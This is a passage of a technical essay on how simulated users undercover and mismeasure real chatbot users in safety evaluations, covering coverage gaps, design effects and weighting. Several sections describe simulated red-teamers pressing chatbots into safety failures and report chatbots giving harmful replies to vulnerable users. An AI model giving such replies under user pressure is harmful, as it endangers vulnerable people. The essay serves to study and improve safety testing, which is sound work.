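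When asked for "diverse" people, a language model tends to give answers that cluster around stereotypes. Paglieri and colleagues searched for a program that would generate more varied personas. They had one model write questionnaires on 50 topics, each with two or three dimensions along which people might differ. Each candidate program produced 25 personas per questionnaire, a model answered the questions as each persona, and six measures scored how widely the answers spread. Over 500 rounds, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite code, altered the programs and kept the best ones. On topics not used in the search, the resulting programs beat all four alternatives, including a dataset of 100,000 personas based on US demographic statistics, on every measure.

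This improves variety, but only along the dimensions that a person or model listed. If the questionnaire covers trust in doctors and tolerance of risk, the personas will spread out on those two, but they may all still write fluent English. Because the personas' answers also come from a language model, the measures show how widely that model can vary its role-play, not whether any real person is close to each point.

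Paglieri and colleagues argue that an evaluator who has covered every kind of person can always re-sample to match a particular population. That is true in principle, but the evaluator still has to get that population's proportions from another source, and re-sampling can't add kinds of people who were never simulated. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026), which uses human data to correct simulated consumer panels, also depends on covering every kind of person. Its method assumes positivity, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of answering.

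### Measuring missing behaviours

A varied list of personas doesn't guarantee varied conversations. The evaluator may include an impatient man who types three words at a time, but the simulated user playing him may write tidy paragraphs and say thank you. This distorts his conversation and leaves too few terse users in the collection of 1,000 conversations.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a way to measure what is missing from a simulated population. They started with 10,000 real conversations, half about coding and half about writing, from WildChat, a public dataset of people talking to ChatGPT. To create a simulated counterpart for each one, a language model extracted the user's goal and a simulated user pursued that goal with another chatbot.

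For the comparison, a language model first describes the user's behaviour in each real or simulated conversation, without mentioning the topic. The description covers, for example, how fully the user specifies requests, when they reveal background information, how they react to answers and how polite they are. An embedding model then converts each description into a list of numbers representing a point in space, so that similar descriptions are close together.

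Next, an algorithm sorts the points into 500 clusters, each representing one pattern of behaviour. If the method works, people should be able to recognise the patterns too. Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

Finally, the researchers compare how the real and simulated conversations are distributed across the clusters. Let P be a cluster's share of the real conversations and Q its share of the simulated ones. Two versions of a measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence capture different failures:

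forward KL = sum over clusters of P × log(P / Q)

backward KL = sum over clusters of Q × log(Q / P)

Forward KL becomes large when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do, and backward KL becomes large in the reverse case. For example, suppose 20% of real users are terse but only 2% of simulated users are, and everyone else is chatty. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.30 and backward KL is 0.15, so the bigger problem is a missing behaviour. If the percentages were reversed, the two values would swap, and the bigger problem would be an invented behaviour. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, so it reflects both problems and is zero when the distributions are identical.

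Two sets of real users won't match exactly either. Mehri and colleagues measured this difference by pairing each real conversation with one from a different person who had a similar goal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two real sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing.

None of the 24 simulators came close to matching real people as well as two groups of real people matched each other. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best at 0.246, almost nine times the difference between the two human groups, and a small Qwen model scored worst at 0.608. On writing, UserLM-8b, a model trained specifically to write users' messages, scored best at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test data. The best general-purpose model scored 0.466. Larger models weren't reliably better, and Llama's 8-billion-parameter model beat its 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks.

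Forward and backward KL were similar for most simulators, so these simulators both missed human behaviours and produced behaviours that humans didn't show. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding conversations, it left out terse, businesslike users who often gave orders and produced too many enthusiastic, grateful users who used many greetings and farewells.

Mixing simulators helped a little. When the researchers chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the divergence fell from 0.246 to 0.226, closing about 9% of the gap to the real-user baseline. Mixing works only if the models miss different things. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a Gemma model that behaved much like it raised the divergence from 0.297 for Gemma alone to 0.346. Many of the 24 simulators closely resembled one another, so an evaluator can't assume that each added model represents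 a new population.

I would treat the exact size of these gaps cautiously. The real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the chatbot they are using. The simulated users also received only a goal, and adding a persona or personal history might have made them more varied. The WildChat data has coverage gaps too, because its users came through a website popular with software developers and the study used only English conversations. A simulator that matched this data perfectly could still be a poor match for people with health questions.

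The study also measures only part of what the coverage formula requires. It shows that terse users are scarce, but not whether they get harmful replies more often than chatty users do. If both groups get harmful replies equally often, the scarcity of terse users does not affect the overall rate.

### Missing combinations of traits

A simulated population can have the right proportion of every trait and still lack some combinations of traits. A set of personas might match the real population on three traits, with 20% distrusting doctors, 10% taking sedatives and 30% believing whatever a chatbot tells them, yet include nobody who has all three. People with all three traits may be the most likely to be hurt.

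Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem in simulated surveys. They gave six language models demographic descriptions of Americans and had them answer 100 questions from either the World Values Survey or the American National Election Studies. They treated each person's full set of answers as a single point, so people who answer most questions alike are close together.

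Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, asks how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one:

respondent coverage gap = d(real to simulated) / d(real to real)

The numerator is the distance within which 95% of real people have a simulated respondent. The denominator is the distance within which 95% of real people have another real person. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated group covers the population as well as another group of real people would. Higher ratios mean that some real people have nobody similar in the simulation.

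When Kumagae and Kaneko used a second human sample in place of the simulated one, the measure came out at the expected 1.00. The role-playing language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the values survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the election survey. Under the main settings, all six did worse than a crude baseline, which scored 1.16 on the values survey and 1.25 on the election survey. The baseline drew each answer separately from the human results, ignoring any connection between answers, such as that between a person's religion and their views on abortion. The result is striking even though the baseline had an advantage, because the researchers built it from the same people they tested it on.

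The models failed in different ways. Measuring the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one showed that some models produced people close to typical respondents and missed the rest, which resembles undercoverage. On the election survey, other models produced people unlike anyone in the human sample, which resembles overcoverage.

Generating more simulated respondents improved the scores slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the values survey, while the crude baseline had reached 1.00. If the trend continued, the models would need 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents per group to reach 1.00, but the improvement was already slowing. Correcting each question's answers to match the human proportions also helped but didn't close the gap. Stronger models and longer reasoning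 lowered some scores, but never below the score of a simple statistical model that kept the correlations between pairs of questions.

These results come from questionnaires, so they don't measure the coverage gap for a set of chatbot conversations. An evaluator could calculate that gap by replacing the survey answers with descriptions of behaviour like those Mehri and colleagues used. This would require a sample of real conversations. A large gap would not show that the people missing from the simulated population get worse replies.

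### Two frames for users at risk

A random sample of chatbot users would contain few vulnerable people, so evaluators who study them often build the sampling frame from clinical knowledge. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which combines five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from the conversation to make 30 user profiles. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. The things a user might want include having a belief confirmed, getting permission for a risky act and hearing that their symptoms are nothing to worry about. Each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

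Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. Its instructions were to stay true to the profile while trying to draw out a safety failure, which makes it a simulated red-teamer. A judge model then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

The scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims received replies that were much less concerning. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on.

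The most useful finding for coverage is that the effect of a user's vulnerability depended on the user's aim. Users with OCD mostly received fairly safe replies, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky plan. An evaluator who had paired OCD only with requests for reassurance, which might seem the natural choice, would have missed the less safe replies.

The grid still leaves out many people. Every profile has one main vulnerability, so no simulated user is both manic and dependent on alcohol. The profiles don't represent differences by sex or gender, and Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that age, education, language and culture also shape how symptoms appear. The instructions forbade the simulated user from directly requesting step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime. This restriction makes the chatbot's failures easier to interpret, but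 it excludes people who ask directly.

Twenty-seven doctors rated the simulated messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and judged only 1% to be clearly artificial. These ratings are good evidence against one kind of overcoverage, in which the simulation contains people who could not exist. They are little evidence against undercoverage, because all 30 profiles could be realistic while thousands of other kinds of people were missing.

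*SAFE-Teen* builds its frame from individual cases instead. Twelve American clinicians helped design its 106 scenarios, which describe teenagers aged 13 to 17 in situations involving suicide risk, medical advice or attachment to a chatbot. The clinicians could base a scenario on a real case, combine several, use a common pattern or invent something plausible.

The scenarios then branch. For example, when the chatbot suggests telling a parent, the software copies the conversation, and the simulated teenager agrees in one copy and declines in the other. Other branches vary how much the teenager reveals and how they react when the chatbot refuses a request. The branching produced 983 versions of the scenarios. Tests with 18 chatbots and two sets of instructions produced 32,555 conversations.

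Without special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria. Telling them the user was a teenager and how to protect teenagers lowered the failure rate to 24.9%. The instructions made the chatbots much less likely to encourage emotional dependence, but they still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of relevant cases.

The overall percentages depend on how many branches the frame includes for each scenario, because a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any branch. The 43.3% is therefore not the share of conversations that went wrong, and it would probably have been lower with fewer branches.

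Because the branches share the same history up to the point where they split, comparing them also shows what happens when a frame lacks a certain behaviour. Chatbots without the special instructions were 11.8 percentage points more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis when the teenager pushed back against a limit. If 30% of real teenagers push back and the rest accept the limit, an evaluation that simulated only the compliant ones would underestimate the failure rate in these situations by 0.3 × 11.8, or about 3.5 points. This omission is plausible because simulated users tend to be agreeable.

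Missing behaviours can distort comparisons as well. Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the special instructions but by only 1.6 points with them. If half of real teenagers decline help and the simulated ones never do, the evaluation will underestimate the failure rate by 8.8 points without the instructions and by 0.8 with them, so the instructions will look 8 points less effective than they are. *Coverage bias in variances, associations, and total error* (2010) raised the same concern about American telephone surveys, where excluding people without landlines could affect relationships between variables as well as averages.

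The clinicians' experience also limits whom *SAFE-Teen* can cover. They know the teenagers who reach their clinics and schools, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot may do so to avoid adults like them. The evaluation doesn't include conversations in other languages or examine young people with marginalised identities separately. Its conversations end after 20 exchanges, so it can't represent someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year. Clinicians rated the realism of some simulated messages, but no teenagers did.

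### When the frame need not match the population

In response to complaints that their 30 profiles don't resemble the public, Weilnhammer and colleagues reasonably argue that a stress test doesn't need them to, just as engineers test a bridge with more than an average day's traffic. Mehri and colleagues similarly accept that differences between simulated and real users can be desirable when testing rare or hostile behaviour, including attacks by a simulated red-teamer.

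This answer is sufficient for claims that a failure can occur, because those claims don't depend on the simulated users being typical. It is also sufficient for comparisons between chatbots, as long as the evaluator states which profiles the comparison covers. A different mix of users could change the ranking, depending on the results for each profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 across the 30 profiles, on a scale where 1 is the lowest possible score. Its average for any single profile therefore cannot have been much above 1.6, so no reweighting of these profiles could make it look dangerous. Several other chatbots did well with some profiles and badly with others, so their ranking could change if, for example, depression counted for more and psychosis for less.

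Even the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends partly on which model plays the users. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had GPT-5 play the users and judge the conversations, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. That is still low, but reweighting the original transcripts would not have revealed the increase.

The answer does not apply to claims about how often failures occur among real users. A failure rate from this grid isn't a minimum for real conversations, because the simulated users were all vulnerable and all trying to draw out a failure. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of conversations like those on the grid and 1% of all others. If the first kind makes up 5% of real use, the overall rate is about 3%. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "clinically meaningful risk floor", which is fair if it means the grid probably missed some kinds of failure. But they also say that even a modest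 risk floor per conversation matters when millions of people use chatbots, which treats the floor as a minimum rate.

An evaluation described as a stress test still has to cover the people most at risk. A developer who wants to claim that a chatbot is safe for vulnerable users can ignore how common each kind of user is, but needs to simulate every important kind. Undercoverage is more serious for that claim than in an ordinary survey. Leaving out 1% of users would hardly affect an average, but that 1% may include everyone the test was meant to protect.

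## How many people a thousand simulated conversations are worth

The illustrative 4% would be less precise than it looks even if the list of personas left nobody out. The usual standard error of 0.6 percentage points assumes 1,000 independent conversations, but the evaluation used 50 personas 20 times each. If the chatbot gives a harmful reply once to the simulated night-shift nurse who distrusts her doctor, it will probably do so again in her other conversations. Twenty conversations with her therefore provide less information about the overall rate of harmful replies than one conversation with each of 20 different nurses.

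This is a matter of sampling error. For now, suppose the frame is a much longer list of personas and the evaluator picked the 50 from it at random.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes of conversations with the same persona are. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between personas. It ranges from 0, when the persona makes no difference to the outcome, to 1, when every conversation with a given persona ends the same way, so conversations after the first add no information.

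The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance of the estimate. With m conversations per persona,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from adding up the m outcomes for one persona. The variance of that sum is the total of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the persona's average, (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the m conversations were independent, this variance would be σ²/m.

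If ρ is 0.3 in the illustrative evaluation, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this rule from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Here, 1,000 conversations carry as much information as about 149 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 2.8–5.2% to about 0.9–7.1%.

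Suppose six of the 50 personas get a harmful reply in a third of their conversations and the other 44 never do. That makes 40 harmful conversations in 1,000, a rate of 4%, and gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.3. The reported rate then depends mainly on how many such personas the evaluator picked. It would have been about 2.7% with four of them and 6% with nine.

The table shows what the evaluator could have done instead, keeping ρ at 0.3 and the rate at 4%.

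| Design (illustrative) | Total conversations | Design effect | Effective conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 personas × 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 149 | 1.6 points |
| 50 personas × 100 | 5,000 | 30.7 | 163 | 1.5 points |
| 100 personas × 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 | 1.2 points |
| 200 personas × 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 personas × 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 points |

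Running five times as many conversations with the same 50 personas barely raises the effective number. It can't exceed 50 / 0.3, or about 167, no matter how many conversations you run. Spreading the original 1,000 conversations over more personas is easy, since a language model can write personas in bulk, but it helps only if the new personas differ from the old ones. A thousand personas that are really 50 types with different names would still count as only 50.

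### Personas, scenarios, runs and simulators

Personas are only one source of variation. Some scenarios are more likely than others to produce harmful replies, whatever the persona. The same persona in the same scenario can also get a safe reply in one run and a harmful one in the next, because both the simulated user and the tested model generate text partly at random. Using a different language model to simulate the user might have produced a different rate of harmful replies.

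If each of the 50 personas goes through the same 20 scenarios once, the sampling variance of the overall rate is

persona variance / 50 + scenario variance / 20 + remaining variance / 1,000

The error from each source shrinks only when the evaluator adds more units of that source, such as more personas or more scenarios. Suppose personas account for 30% of the variance in outcomes, scenarios for 10% and everything else for 60%. The standard error is then 2.1 points, the same as 86 independent conversations would give. The scenarios contribute nearly as much uncertainty as the personas, although they vary much less, because there are only 20 of them. An evaluator planning to write another 50 personas might reduce the error more by writing scenarios instead.

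The remaining variance arises partly because some personas do badly only in certain scenarios, and partly because some outcomes change from run to run. Separating these two sources requires running the same persona in the same scenario several times. These repeats are a poor way to make the overall rate more precise, but they show whether the chatbot fails reliably in a given situation or once in 20 attempts, which a developer trying to fix the failure would want to know.

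The formula also needs the variance between simulator models, divided by the number of models. With only one model, the divisor is 1 and the evaluator cannot estimate this variance, so most published standard errors omit it.

Which sources of error count depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these 50 personas and 20 scenarios, the first two terms disappear and the standard error is about 0.5 points. Such a claim is legitimate for a fixed test that a developer runs on every new version. It becomes misleading when a reader takes the 50 personas as examples of a wider group, as their writers usually intend.

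Comparisons between two versions can be more precise if both face the same personas. Suppose each version's rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the versions face different sets of personas, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If they face the same 50 personas, and a draw of personas that raises one rate usually raises the other, the standard error of the difference is smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between the rates, it would be about 1.0 point.

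The evaluator can resample whole personas to get a standard error without estimating every component. A script draws 50 personas from the 50 with replacement, takes all 20 conversations for each, calculates the rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of those rates is the estimated standard error. Resampling single conversations, as many standard tools do by default, gives the misleading 0.6 again. If the scenarios also represent a wider set, the script has to resample them too.

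### When the evaluation finds no failures

Clustering matters even more when a harm is so rare that it never appears in the evaluation. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

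Zero failures in 1,000 independent conversations therefore put the failure rate below 0.3%. With 149 effective conversations, the limit is 2%. For a chatbot that has a million such conversations a month, these limits correspond to 3,000 and 20,000 harmful conversations.

The pattern of six vulnerable personas also leads to the same figure. If none of 50 randomly chosen personas is vulnerable, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/50, or 6%, on the share of vulnerable personas in the list. If each vulnerable persona would get a harmful reply in a third of conversations, the limit on the overall rate of harmful replies is 2%. If they would get one in every conversation, the limit is 6%, whether the evaluator runs 20 conversations per persona or 2,000.

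If an evaluation finds no failures, the evaluator can't use it to estimate how strongly failures cluster, and has to take ρ from somewhere else, such as an older version of the chatbot that did fail. If ρ is 0.3 and each persona has 20 conversations, bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 1,000 personas and 20,000 conversations. With one conversation per persona, it would take 3,000 of each. All these limits apply to the simulated population and don't account for simulated users behaving differently from real ones.

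### Why asking again doesn't produce another person

A real nurse would also behave somewhat consistently, so part of the clustering is realistic, but language models produce too much of it. Suchecki and Florès measured the excess using 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They turned each respondent into a persona with 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and answers about 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, and the researchers compared these answers with the real person's.

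For humans and models alike, the researchers used a regression to predict each answer from the 31 attributes, always testing the predictions on people left out of the fit. They then put the predictable part on a common scale:

persona-explained variance = R² × variance of the simulated answers / variance of the human answers

R² is the share of a source's own variance that the regression predicts. Averaged over the 15 questions, the persona explained 0.192 of the variance in human answers. The variance it explained in the models' answers, also expressed as a share of human variance, was 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times the human figure. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona explained more variance in each model's answers than the total variance in human answers.

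The attributes left 0.808 of the variance in people's answers unexplained, a remainder that includes personal history, passing moods and measurement error. They left 0.255 unexplained for Gemini and 0.147 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated answers followed the typical answer for a given profile more closely than real people's answers did, yet their correlations with the answers of the particular person behind the persona were only 0.28 and 0.26. A regression fitted to human answers reached a correlation of 0.44 with the same attributes.

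Random error in the human answers could make people look less predictable than they are, but it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the whole gap between people and GPT-5-mini.

Suchecki and Florès tested whether repetition restores the missing variety by having GPT-5-mini answer all 15 questions three times for 1,000 of the personas. It gave the same answer in 70.5% of pairs of runs. The run-to-run variance was 0.098 in human units, which is 12% of the 0.808 variance in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain. They left Gemini out of this test because its settings made its answers nearly deterministic.

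Re-prompting the simulated nurse 20 times therefore gives a good estimate of how the model plays this nurse, but captures very little of the variety among nurses who fit the description. Turning up the model's randomness would add variation, but not the stable kind that makes one nurse consistently more reckless than another. Making the persona vaguer doesn't recover the missing variety either. When the researchers withheld the three attributes that mattered most for each question, the variance explained by the persona fell by about half, and the most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%.

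The repeated runs also provide one of the few measured values of ρ, which averaged 0.825 across the questions and ranged from 0.645 for interest in politics to 0.947 for personal responsibility for climate change. At 0.825, 20 runs of each of 50 personas would be worth about 60 independent answers. If the 0.192 is taken as ρ for real people matching the same persona, 20 such people per persona would be worth about 215.

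The 0.825 figure comes from survey answers, and ρ should be lower for harm labels, possibly much lower. Small differences can grow over a ten-turn conversation, the tested model adds its own randomness, and the evaluator may change the scenario between runs. The 0.3 in the example is an assumption, and a real evaluation should replace it with an estimate from its own transcripts.

### Two exchange rates between simulated and real respondents

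The effective sample size is the number of independent simulated conversations that would give the same precision. Converting it into a number of real people also requires accounting for the simulation's bias, which takes human data to measure. Two research groups have proposed ways to do this conversion, both for surveys.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) ask in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* how many simulated answers should go into a confidence interval. The interval is too wide to be useful with very few answers, but with very many it narrows around the model's average and misses the human one. In their illustration, 40% of people but 60% of simulated respondents say yes, and the interval stops containing the true value at about 18 answers.

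The right number of simulated answers depends on how far the model is from people, so the researchers estimate it from calibration questions that people have already answered. For each question, they build an interval from the first k simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. For 95% intervals, they choose the largest k for which the intervals miss on at most 2.5% of the questions, at that k and at every smaller one. The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human average comes from a sample. When an interval misses the true average, the sample average falls even farther from the interval only about half the time, so the observed misses may be half the real ones.

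Huang and colleagues explain this number by comparing the model to a call centre staffed by a few real people, chosen at random from the population, with each query going to one of them. Calling 10,000 times would reveal the staff's average opinion very precisely but reveal nothing about anyone else. The method estimates the number of staff by dividing the chosen k by a factor used to widen the intervals, which was 2 in the experiments.

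The study tested eight language models on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys of Americans and 412 mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, where its simulated answers were worth about 58 human respondents. On the mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate schoolchildren's right and wrong answers, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. The confidence intervals are valid on average over questions similar to the calibration set, but they are not guaranteed to be valid for any particular question.

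Bang and colleagues use a simpler definition. A simulator is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

r = V / G

V is the average variance of a single person's answer, and G is the simulator's mean squared error. If the true rate among real users in the illustrative evaluation is 7%, the formula again gives a value of about 70 people for the 1,000 conversations. With the clustered standard error of 1.6 instead of 0.6, they are worth 56. Removing the sampling error, with unlimited personas and conversations, would raise the number to only 72 because the bias would remain.

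The researchers tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven large survey programmes. Thirteen models estimated the percentage of people choosing each option, while three small open models each answered as an individual. The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, they were worth 7 to 49, mainly because those polls came from the United States and western Europe, where all the models do better. For comparison, predicting an equal share for every option was worth 4 respondents, and using another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the open models.

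The results behind these averages varied widely. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model, was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but between 13 and 79 on the other programmes. Because the General Social Survey is widely published, this gap suggests that the model remembered the results. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. Simulating a panel of 16 separate personas wasn't reliably more accurate than asking for the percentages directly.

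Adding more models barely helped because they mostly made the same mistakes. Together, the 16 models were worth 25 respondents; if their errors had been unrelated, they would have been worth 207. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. A similar harm rate from a second simulator is therefore only limited evidence that the first rate is accurate.

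Each additional real respondent, by contrast, improves the estimate. A sample of n people combined with a simulator worth r people is worth n + r people, provided that the simulator's estimate gets the same weight as r people. For example, 50 interviews combined with a simulator worth 31 people are worth 81. The weight need not be exact, since any weight up to 2r still gives a better estimate than ignoring the simulator. Methods such as prediction-powered inference also use the human answers to correct the simulator's bias.

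The 58 and the 23 estimate different quantities, because the questions, models and definitions differ. When Bang and colleagues applied a version of the call-centre formula to their own data, it gave roughly half their figure but ranked the models almost identically. Huang and colleagues need an interval wide enough for nearly all questions, including those where the model does badly, whereas r reflects average squared error.

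Neither number can be applied to a harm rate, because predicting how Americans answer a poll is a different task from writing a worried person's messages to a chatbot. A given error is also worth fewer respondents when the event is rare. An error of three points is worth 278 respondents on a question that splits people evenly, but only 43 when the true rate is 4%. To calculate r for a safety evaluation, a developer would need a set of situations in which both real and simulated users have talked to the same chatbot. Still, the survey results make it hard to believe that a typical set of 1,000 simulated conversations is as informative as conversations with 1,000 people.

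### Hand-picked personas and Meng's formula

So far the 50 personas have been a random draw from a longer list, but in practice a person or a language model usually makes them up. They are then not a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The nurse is on the list because someone found her plausible, so a standard error calculated from the 50 personas estimates, at best, how much the result would vary across other lists the same author might have written.

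Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the error that selection causes when a sample isn't random:

sample average − population average = c × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The first factor, c, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the outcome, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The identity holds however the sample was selected. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between selection and outcome divided by f, and rearranging this gives the identity.

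Only random selection reliably keeps c close to zero, typically within about 1/√N for a population of N. Even a tiny c can make a large sample much less accurate. Using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With a correlation of that size, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400.

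Suppose a developer has logs of one million health conversations, and 4% of them contain a harmful reply. An employee picks 1,000 as the basis for personas and scenarios. If the employee slightly prefers tidy, easily summarised conversations, and these go wrong less often, the correlation c might be −0.003. The error would then be −0.003 × 31.6 × 0.196, or −1.9 points, so about 2.1% of the selected conversations would contain a harmful reply. The selection would estimate the overall rate about as accurately as 110 randomly chosen conversations. A random draw of 1,000 would typically produce a correlation of around 0.001 in either direction, which gives the usual standard error of 0.6 points.

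If c stays the same, the error relative to the random benchmark grows with the square root of the population, so it is ten times larger for a chatbot with 100 times as many users. The formula also explains why a big sample feels safer than it is. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that a sample containing 99% of a population would be nearly perfect even with some bias, but that this intuition fails for samples well short of 99%. Any set of personas falls far short of that share of a chatbot's users.

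The formula applies directly only when the sampled units belong to the real population, as conversations picked from logs do. Invented personas don't, so f and c can't be calculated for a wholly invented list. The formula also covers only selection error, and any difference between the simulated conversation and the logged one is a separate source of error.

Even in polls of real people, the standard error can omit much of the total error. *Survey Statistics* (2026) describes an analysis by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman of 4,221 polls taken shortly before 608 American state-level elections. The polls' total error was about twice what their reported margins implied. *Survey Statistics Total Margin of Error II* (2026) reports Raphael Nishimura's warning against doubling every margin, because small, careful probability samples often have less total error than huge samples of volunteers.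 We have even less reason to expect one correction factor to suit every simulation.

### Weighting to real usage

A developer with usage data can at least correct the proportions. It sorts real conversations into groups, sorts the simulated ones in the same way, and weights each group's simulated harm rate by its real share:

weighted rate = sum over groups of real share × simulated harm rate

Suppose five of the 50 personas are in crisis and get a harmful reply in 22 of their 100 conversations, while the other 45 get one in 18 of their 900. The overall rate is 4%. If people in crisis account for 1% of real conversations in the logs, compared with 10% of the simulated ones, the weighted rate is 0.01 × 22% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.2%. Writing many crisis personas was a sensible way to find failures, but it inflated the estimate of how common they are, and the weighting corrects that error.

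The shares should match the estimand: shares of conversations give a rate per conversation, not per user.

Weighting works poorly when a common kind of user is rare in the simulation. If one persona represents late-night users, who make up 20% of real conversations, each of that persona's 20 transcripts counts ten times. The unequal weights alone multiply the variance by about 2.7. Worse, a fifth of the final rate depends on how the simulator portrays one persona.

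Weighting can't correct for a group with no simulated members. The developer also can't weight by traits its logs don't show, such as whether a user distrusts doctors or has been drinking. If distrustful users get more harmful replies and are too rare among the personas in every group, the weighted rate will still be too low. In Meng's terms, weighting removes only the part of the correlation between selection and harm that the groups account for. Logs also describe past users, and a new feature or news story can change who uses the system.

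Weighting doesn't change what happens inside a conversation either. If the simulated nurse explains her problem more clearly than real nurses do, her conversation is still unrealistic after it is weighted correctly. Weighting can even make the total less accurate if the original errors had been cancelling out, as in Hou and Wang's worked example.

A developer that has logs and permission to use them can avoid some of this by drawing real conversations at random and building one persona and one scenario from each. A thousand such pairs, run once each, would be a probability sample of the logged situations. If few of them came from the same users, the design effect would be close to 1, and the usual standard error would be roughly right for estimating how often the chatbot would reply harmfully if this simulator replaced the people in the logs.

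## Measurement error: how simulated users behave differently from people

Even if a developer draws its scenarios at random from its logs, a language model, not a person, writes the user's messages. The resulting measurement error builds up over the conversation, because each message determines what the tested model must respond to next.

Suppose the night-shift nurse drank some wine before asking about her sleeping pills. In this invented example, the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 2% of conversations where the wine comes up and 12% of those where it doesn't. The simulated nurse mentions the wine in her first message 90% of the time, but real people in her position do so only 30% of the time. If the user hasn't mentioned alcohol, the chatbot asks about it half the time and gets an honest answer. The wine therefore comes up in 95% of the simulated conversations and 65% of the real ones,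 and the rates of harmful replies are 2.5% and 5.5%.

The user's later messages also affect how often the chatbot gives a harmful reply. If the chatbot refuses to approve a double dose but has a 10% chance of giving in each time the user insists, a user who accepts the refusal never gets a harmful reply, while one who insists up to three times gets one 27% of the time.

If the evaluator groups conversations by how the user behaves, and the chatbot treats real and simulated users alike within each group, then

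measurement bias = sum over kinds of conduct of (simulated share − real share) × failure rate with that conduct

Evaluators need to know how differently simulated users behave from people, and how strongly the tested model's failures depend on user behavior. Researchers have measured both, but usually in separate studies.

### People in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models behave as customers in tau-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents. Each of its 165 tasks gives the customer a goal, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and the agent has to handle the request by searching and editing a database without breaking company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 American adults play the customer instead, with three conversations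 per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. Both groups dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

The comparison covers four dimensions of behaviour, each made up of several simple counts. The table gives some of the larger differences.

| Dimension | Example of a count | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
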